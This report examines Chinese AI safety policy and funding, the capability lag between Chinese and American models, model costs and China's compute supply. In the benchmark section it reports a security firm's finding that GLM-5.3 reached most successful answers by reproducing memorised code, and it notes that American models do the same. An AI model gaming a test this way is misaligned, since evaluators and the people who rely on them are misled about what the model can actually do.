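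Concordia's 2026 report found that official concern had shifted from what AI systems say to what they do, as agents spread. It also found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a two-week visit in July, Nathan Labenz says Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 such papers a month by the middle of 2026, up from a couple a month in 2023. These counts reflect researchers' interest in safety but don't show whether Alibaba or Moonshot uses the results.

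Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, since it wrote a risk-management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Lingua Sinica accuses it of amplifying China's promises. But it also publishes unfavorable findings about Chinese developers. For example, its *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a state-affiliated think tank had found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

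Sheehan and Singer (2025), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, make the most careful case that official concern is real. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* examines a framework published in September 2025 by TC260, a standards committee under the internet regulator. The framework's drafters warned that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. They proposed leaving dangerous weapons data out of training and building in circuit breakers for emergencies.

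The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer think it was meant mainly for a domestic audience rather than as diplomacy, partly because TC260 released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week and not at the UN General Assembly a week later. They also expected officials to turn it into standards quickly, and ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. However, Sheehan and Singer wrote that controlling political content would remain the priority and that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk.

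Their prediction has held up fairly well. By September 2026 officials were drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Tse said would be the first of its kind in the world. But some of their advisers still rank loss of control low. The think tank that tested the coding models called it a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. One reason, according to Chan (2026) in *China is scared of AI*, is that Chinese companies have limited compute and see slower progress, so they expect the moment when AI rapidly improves itself to be a long way off.

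China has no single body like the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. Paul Triolo, who also reported from the Shanghai conference, thinks foreigners have been wrong to look for one, because Beijing is building a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies instead. The formal version of that network is the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that the association had eminent leaders but no dedicated staff or budget, and worked mainly on diplomacy. Triolo concedes that Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most capable tester in the network, has no evident legal power to demand a company's model before release.

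Chinese developers publish few safety policies of their own. Labenz's best guess is that the companies and the government both accept that the government sets standards, and that a company would be overstepping if it published its own. This would explain the missing policies, but it explains the missing test results less well, because a company can publish its score on someone else's test.

State media's scorn for Amodei's proposed slowdown is poor evidence that China is indifferent to AI risk. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight models. Judging by its handling of COVID-19, Beijing would then close itself off and not share what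 had happened. Even strong Chinese concern could therefore be hard for foreigners to see.

### Money and careers

In October 2026 ChinaTalk argued that both of these accounts miss the main obstacle, a lack of funding and jobs. A Chinese graduate who worries about AI can take an underfunded PhD or compete for a handful of jobs. In San Francisco or London, a graduate with the same worry can find a very well-paid career, often at a nonprofit funded by a rich donor.

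China has 539 billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion, according to Forbes, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable field. But the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership and requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept supervision. The government wants private donors to support schools and hospitals, not to set a political agenda. In 2023, health and education received 62 per cent of donations, and scientific research received about 10 per cent.

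A separate law from the same year requires foreign donors to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Many Chinese nonprofits got 80 to 90 per cent of their money from foreign sources before the law, and about the same share from domestic sources after it.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable giving, 2023 | About $21 billion | $557 billion |
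| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |

ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and found almost no comparable funding for independent work in China. According to Concordia AI, Chinese experts were already discussing a minimum level of funding for safety research in 2024.

The state fills part of the gap, but the large state-backed institutions that do safety work all have other responsibilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to focusing on safety, but it also builds its own models. ChinaTalk's deeper worry is that some ideas won't survive, because researchers in state institutions can seldom spend years on a question that neither the government nor any company cares about, as a small Western nonprofit can. Labenz found that professors do most of the safety work in China, and credits the freedom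 of American nonprofits for nearly the whole Western field.

Some Chinese firms do make money from safety. A company must register a generative AI service with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, and the required self-assessment runs to more than 100 pages, according to Lawfare. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a reporter posed as a student startup and asked vendors on the shopping site Taobao for help with registration. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000), and one promised to write the documents in 15 working days.

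More serious firms, such as RealAI, attack a client's model to find its weaknesses, monitor it after release and publish research on loss of control. RealAI wouldn't tell the reporter how many customers it had. BotSmart sells tests of "ideological alignment". Baidu, ByteDance and the games company NetEase also offer safety services, and Z.ai says it uses NetEase to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release.

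These firms have customers because the law requires registration. As long as regulators ask mostly about political content, clients have little reason to pay for tests for biological weapons risks. If a mandatory standard for agents required harder tests, the same firms could sell them.

ChinaTalk's explanation accounts for the lack of independent organisations better than it accounts for how companies behave. Alibaba doesn't need a charity to pay for a safety team, and neither does DeepSeek after its funding rounds in 2026. Funding also depends partly on what people believe. The Party chose the laws that keep independent groups small, and a Chinese billionaire who cared enough could probably pay for safety research at an approved university.

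### Do chip restrictions leave less for safety tests?

Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai blamed the United States for some of the neglect. They argued that laboratories short of compute will test less thoroughly, and that the United States would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety.

This is unconvincing for ordinary tests. Most involve giving a finished model questions or tasks and scoring what it does. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and tests it with 10,000 questions, using 10,000 tokens for each answer, or 100 million in total. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, so the test needs about 1/450,000 of the training compute. A much heavier test, in which an agent attempts 1,000 tasks ten times each and uses a million tokens per attempt, needs about 1/4,500. Both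 fractions would be higher because chips generate text less efficiently than they train, but they would still be small.

Outsiders can also run many of these tests. Concordia scores 47 models from around the world on hacking, biological, chemical, manipulation and loss-of-control risks.

Some safety work does use a lot of compute. Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and then compared the model with a similar version trained with that data left in, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Training a second version of such a large model is expensive, even if both versions start from the same base. A monitoring model that reads everything users send also uses chips every day that could otherwise serve customers.

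The restrictions may do more harm by using up engineers' time. Graylin notes that engineers have to adapt models to Chinese chips and can't test for anything else while they do.

Labenz thinks that most of the reported American advantage in safeguards would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic, although the other American developers have far better access to chips than the Chinese ones. Anthropic sponsors Labenz's podcast, but Adam Gleave of the testing organisation FAR.AI also ranks OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the hardest to trick into giving harmful answers, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then Chinese models. If compute were the main obstacle to stronger safeguards, Google and xAI should be much closer to the top. A shortage of compute also wouldn't prevent a developer from publishing its results, since publishing requires none.

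### Five kinds of evidence

People who disagree about Chinese safety efforts are often citing different things.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, as Elmgren and colleagues report | Whether they keep them |
| Legal duty | Companies must register public AI services | Whether the duty covers catastrophic risks |
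| Test performed | Z.ai says it has NetEase test for dangerous capabilities | What the tests found |
| Result published | Five of ten leading developers published some safety results in a year, by Concordia's count | What they tested and kept private |
| Release held back or weakened | Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training | Whether the motive was safety, the law or money |

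Remler's point about biological testing concerns published results. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for most Chinese models but cautions that companies could have run tests privately, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The lack of disclosure is still a reason for concern, since outsiders can't rely on tests they never hear about.

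Sheehan and Singer rely mainly on official guidance, which is more binding than a promise but less binding than a legal duty. The 2026 version of the TC260 framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it gives no outside evaluator a legal right to ongoing access, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express).

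Holding back a release is more persuasive than a promise because the company may lose users. But several recent cases followed a government proposal of 16 October 2026 to ban exports of AI with strong hacking abilities, so they may show obedience more than conviction. Moonshot announced its cuts to cyber capabilities eight days after the proposal. It probably could not have retrained the model in response in that time, though it may have known about the proposal in advance. Z.ai acted earlier. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the company carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August.

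## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates made in 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best publicly available American ones. A few rankings showed the two countries almost level in the summer, but by late November the leading Chinese model was far behind on one widely followed index. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because testers measure different abilities and calculate the lag differently.

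### How CAISI turns scores into months

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) explained how it converts test scores into a lag in months. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams whose questions vary in difficulty. The AI models take the place of the students, and the questions are tasks from benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

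Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, p / (1 − p), as e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). If two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

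CAISI estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together from its table of results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It expresses ability in points, and a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as good (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. On a hard task that V4 Pro solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 per cent of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99 per cent of the time, so two models of very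 different ability can look almost equal on an easy test.

CAISI estimates the lag by plotting each model's ability against its release date and finding when American models reached the Chinese model's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way. American models gained around 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 a month, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests affects the estimated gap far more. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

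The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. This is only roughly true of V4 Pro, which was close to the best American models at mathematics but far behind them at hacking.

### Public tests and private ones

The table gives some of the scores behind the estimate for V4 Pro.

| Test | Who can see the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Anyone | 90% | 96% |
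| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics competition) | Anyone | 96% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | Anyone | 74% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | Anyone | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Anyone | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | The ARC Prize Foundation and a few others | 46% | 79% |
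| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | CAISI | 44% | 78% |

Critics complain that nobody can reproduce CAISI's result because two of the nine tests are private, according to takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian article. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. There is some reason for suspicion, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. When CAISI published an earlier study of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

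Public tests leak. Once the tasks and answers are online, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. Irregular, a security firm, hid flaws in open-source code for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to find. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the firm examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen American models do this too, so leakage doesn't inflate only Chinese models' scores.

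To reduce bias, CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI lists CTF-Archive-Diamond, which shows the widest gap in the table at 39 percentage points, as a public test. One critic, takoekino.pro, wrongly gives it as an example of a closed test where V4 Pro did badly.

So neither secrecy nor leakage can explain the whole pattern. On GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests, the best models score close to 100 per cent and have little room to pull ahead. The gaps are widest where a model must carry out a long task or solve an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. SWE-Bench Verified is an exception, because it tests practical programming, yet V4 Pro came within seven points. Its problems may also have leaked, because they are bugs from well-known public projects.

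The same pattern had appeared in November 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with GPT-5's 92, but only 40 per cent on a hacking test, compared with GPT-5's 74.

Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese state telecoms research academy, said Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic capabilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and using tools, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

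In July CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 in the same way and found it about level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 80 for Claude Mythos Preview. Its score was no better than V4 Pro's and well below that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI is unlikely to have handicapped the model, since it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10 per cent.

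Chinese coding models may do better on other private or difficult tests. GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, an outside test built on difficult software projects, according to KrASIA. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. Either Z.ai improved its model a good deal over the summer, or PortBench suits GLM models badly, or both.

### Hacking tests

Government testers have studied hacking more closely than any other ability. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

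The estimate comes from two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, models had five tries at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

The harder kind of test simulates a whole attack. In "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to get through a company's network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never been among the best models at hacking, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on this test. The range in the headline therefore fits GLM-5.2 better. UK AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has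 fewer of them. It also notes that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the strongest American models on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack. The model earns some points for intermediate results, such as crashing the program, and the most points for being able to run any code on the target.

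| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 earned 32 per cent of the marks, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, because it got further into each attack, though it never completed one. The last stage matters most to an attacker. The two institutes did not give the lag in months, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

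Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. On 17 September, CAISI found that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*) and about four months behind leading American systems (Reuters, *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different set of hacking tests, from the research group Epoch AI, and puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models.

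Whether the lag is four months or six to seven matters for predictions of when a Chinese model will match Mythos. Four months before GLM-5.3 is mid-April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Six or seven months before it is January or February, when no American company had released a model as good at hacking. Anthropic's own tests support the shorter lag, since GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent. A Chinese model may therefore have come close to Mythos on one important skill months before most forecasters expected, though that would not make it equal to Mythos at everything else.

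### Indexes and rankings

Epoch AI also reports that every model that led its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average in the first five months of 2026. Epoch AI had put that gap at three months in October 2025.

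Some of the difference between the four-month estimate and CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro may come from how the lag is measured. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has 151.6 points. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, has 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind GPT-5, which it roughly matched, and five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, which had clearly passed its level. Kimi K2.6's margin of error runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

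Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes another index. Kimi K3 ranked third on it in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models.

By 27 November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47 points. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of this gap arose because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do less well, including one that measures how often a model makes up facts.

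Tom's Hardware also projects that the lag could reach nine months if American companies succeed in blocking distillation further. The article bases this partly on Barry's figure, which covers only hacking, and partly on a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

Reports that express the gap as a percentage give much smaller figures. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reports that it was about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in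 March.

This kind of percentage is hard to interpret. In past editions, Stanford has compared scores on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena's points work much like CAISI's, so a lead of 400 points gives ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Suppose the leading model has 1,500 points and its rival has 2.7 per cent fewer, or about 1,460. The leader should win 56 per cent of votes between them, a small but real advantage.

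However, the zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so percentage gaps depend on where it is set. CAISI gave V4 Pro 37 per cent fewer points than GPT-5.5. If it had added 10,000 points to every model's score, the gap would have shrunk to 4 per cent, even though both models would have solved the same tasks. A 3 per cent gap on one scale therefore can't be compared directly with a 28 per cent gap on another, such as the one between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2.

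Popular votes also don't measure how well a model does difficult work. A voter can usually tell which answer reads better or which small web page looks nicer, but can't easily tell whether a model would find a fault in a large program after six hours. Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding ranking within hours of its launch, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The same week, it completed no attacks on ExploitBench. The two results are compatible, and Arena's is probably more useful to a company choosing a model to design its website.

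Developers' own figures deserve more caution, although they don't always show the developer's model ahead. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted the results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. On the 35 tests Moonshot selected, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Fable 5, the best American model, on only 12.

### Months and ability

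| Estimate by | Published | Chinese models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
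| CAISI, as given by Reuters | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag on hacking seems to have shortened between 2025 and the summer of 2026. The trend in general capability is much less clear. In May The Decoder compared CAISI's chart, which showed American models pulling away, with one from Artificial Analysis, which showed a roughly constant gap. None of the estimates of general capability in the table covers Kimi K3 or any later model, so the evidence that Chinese models fell further behind in the autumn comes mainly from Artificial Analysis, which had just changed its index.

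The gap also depends on the date of the comparison. It is smallest when a Chinese developer releases a new model and then widens until the next release, as it did for Kimi K3 over the summer. China Daily reports that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months, but he may be describing the period just after a release, when the gap is shorter than its average over the whole year.

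The difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. If American models gain one point a month on some index and Chinese models reach each level six months later, the Chinese models are six points behind. If the American models then speed up to two points a month, the gap widens to 12 points over the next six months, even though the lag is still six months.

American progress may have sped up in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, American models rose from 150 points in August 2025 to 158 the following April, or about one point a month. By early November, Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), a rise of more than two points a month. UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with American models from before the large improvements of April 2026, but cautioned that this estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would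 repeat those improvements as quickly.

The Sentinel forecasters' target for a Chinese model is 160 points by March 2027. GPT-5.5 Pro had almost reached that score in April 2026, so a Chinese model that reached it in March 2027 would be about 11 months behind GPT-5.5 Pro and would score far below Fable 5.2.

### Models that the public can't use

All these lags measure the time between release dates, but companies finish models before they release them. The lag between completion dates is the public lag plus the time the American company held its model back, minus the time the Chinese company held back its own. If OpenAI held a model back for three months and Z.ai held back an equally good one for one month, a public lag of six months would mean a lag of eight months between completion dates.

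American developers probably wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it. Anthropic has kept Mythos from the general public, while Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests, according to Reuters. Chinese developers also win users largely by releasing good models quickly and cheaply, which gives them a reason not to wait. But outsiders seldom learn when either side finished a model, so they can't tell how much this difference adds to the American lead.

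Leaving out a restricted model can change a comparison a great deal. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent when CAISI ran ExploitBench on it. Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy access to, scored 38 per cent, and Mythos Preview, which was restricted, scored 57 per cent. Including Mythos Preview widens the gap from 17 percentage points to 36.

Only the lag between publicly available models matters to someone deciding which model to buy. The lag between laboratories' best internal models matters more to Amodei's argument that AI is now speeding up AI research, because Anthropic and OpenAI can use their best models for research before anyone else has them. How much this helps their research also depends on how widely each company lets its staff use the model and how much compute they have to run it.

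### What the models cost

Chinese models usually cost less than American ones of similar ability, but how much less depends on the comparison. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was similarly cheap and did about as well on public tests. It measured the cost of finishing a task, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

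This was an improvement for DeepSeek. In a similar CAISI comparison in September 2025, GPT-5-mini matched or beat DeepSeek V3.1 and cost about 35 per cent less, according to TechRepublic.

The savings look much larger in comparisons with Anthropic's bigger models. UK AISI estimated the cost of one 100-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones" and the average cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

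| | Long attempt (100 million tokens) | Per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek's figure is so low partly because agents reread most of their earlier work at every step, and developers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. In the spring DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million tokens for such text, so rereading 100 million tokens would cost $1.45, close to the British estimate. OpenAI charged about five times as much for GPT-5.4 mini. For new text, though, V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini, so the saving depends heavily on the kind of work.

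A low price can make up for some lack of ability. A user could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the cost of one task with Opus 4.5. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, and the user could recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success would be 99 per cent. In practice the chance is lower, because a model tends to repeat the same failures. Repetition also doesn't help with tasks that the model can't do at all, or where the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

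Price may still decide what most customers use. The American coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, which made it much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. American companies have also begun to compete for these customers. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American startup Thinking Machines released in November, scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Tom's Hardware reports.

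### What would settle the size and trend of the lag

The most useful new evidence would be a full set of CAISI's tests on the Chinese models of autumn 2026, above all Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4. Testers would need to use the same tasks for every model, or retest the older models whenever the tasks changed. Otherwise a change in the tasks can look like a change in how far Chinese models trail.

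Private tests would persuade more people if neither government controlled them. One model is the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps private the set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used. Testers could also publish their private tasks after retiring them, so that critics could check old results without spoiling new ones.

It would also help if everyone reported the difference in ability alongside the number of months. Better information about unreleased models is harder to get, but companies could disclose when they finished training a model without revealing how they built it.

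Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, six months and a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If the general lag is still about six months, the two models should score about the same on PortBench and the other difficult tests. On the same assumption, a Chinese model should match Fable 5.2 by around May 2027.

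## How much computing power they have and where it comes from

Chinese developers get their AI chips from four sources. Nvidia sells them some under American licences, smugglers bring in others, data centres abroad rent them some, and Huawei and other Chinese companies make the rest. In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict renting chips abroad, which had been the fastest-growing of the four sources.

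### How much arithmetic a training run takes

When a model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Only the active parameters count, because most large models now consist of many parts, called experts, and send each token through just a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took

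6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. At $2 an hour, this gives the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million. As a check, dividing the training run's operations by the chip-hours gives about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip. That is a third of the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a believable rate for a large training run.

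The estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, is slightly lower, at about 3 × 10^24 operations (32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens). Later models are larger, but their total parameter counts are a poor guide to how much larger the training runs were. If Kimi K3 uses the same share of its 2.8 trillion parameters as K2 did, about 90 billion are active, and training on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek V4 Pro would take about 10^25, assuming 50 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens. The last two figures are illustrative and could easily be off by a factor of two.

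The formula also leaves out most post-training, as well as failed runs and all the small experiments that come before the big one.

### The total supply

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies would have access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026), a compilation of public estimates.

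| Source | H100-equivalents, end of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 1.7 million | 38% |
| Smuggled chips | About 1 million | 22% |
| Chips rented abroad | About 1 million | 22% |
| Legal imports | 0.85 million | 18% |

On these figures, more than 60 per cent of the supply came from outside China. A month before the new American rule, IFP forecast that the total would reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with foreign rental growing to 2.8 million. If rental stayed at 1 million instead, the total would be about 7 million, and if it disappeared, about 6 million. In either case China's supply would still grow in 2027, but by roughly 30 to 50 per cent instead of nearly doubling.

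Estimates of the American advantage vary widely, mostly because they compare different things. According to Epoch AI's data, the United States had nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in September and China just over 14 per cent, a ratio of about five to one. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the advantage at about tenfold in April. ChinaTalk based its estimate of the lag on a sixteenfold advantage, but that figure compares only the leading developers and includes what the Chinese ones rent abroad. The Institute for Progress calculated an advantage of 21 to 49 times, but that covers only chips made in 2026 and assumes that none reach China by sale or smuggling.

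All these numbers are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found its own estimate so uncertain that it called for the US government to monitor cloud companies' operations, if only to learn how much computing power China has.

### Licensed sales

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the US government required a licence for that chip too in April 2025. The US government relented in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

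The United States has also loosened its restrictions on a better chip, Nvidia's H200. Until January 2026 the Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse any application to sell the H200 to China. Since 15 January it has considered applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The seller has to certify that there is enough supply for American customers and have the chips tested in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to vet its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The US government also capped the volume and imposed a 25 per cent tariff.

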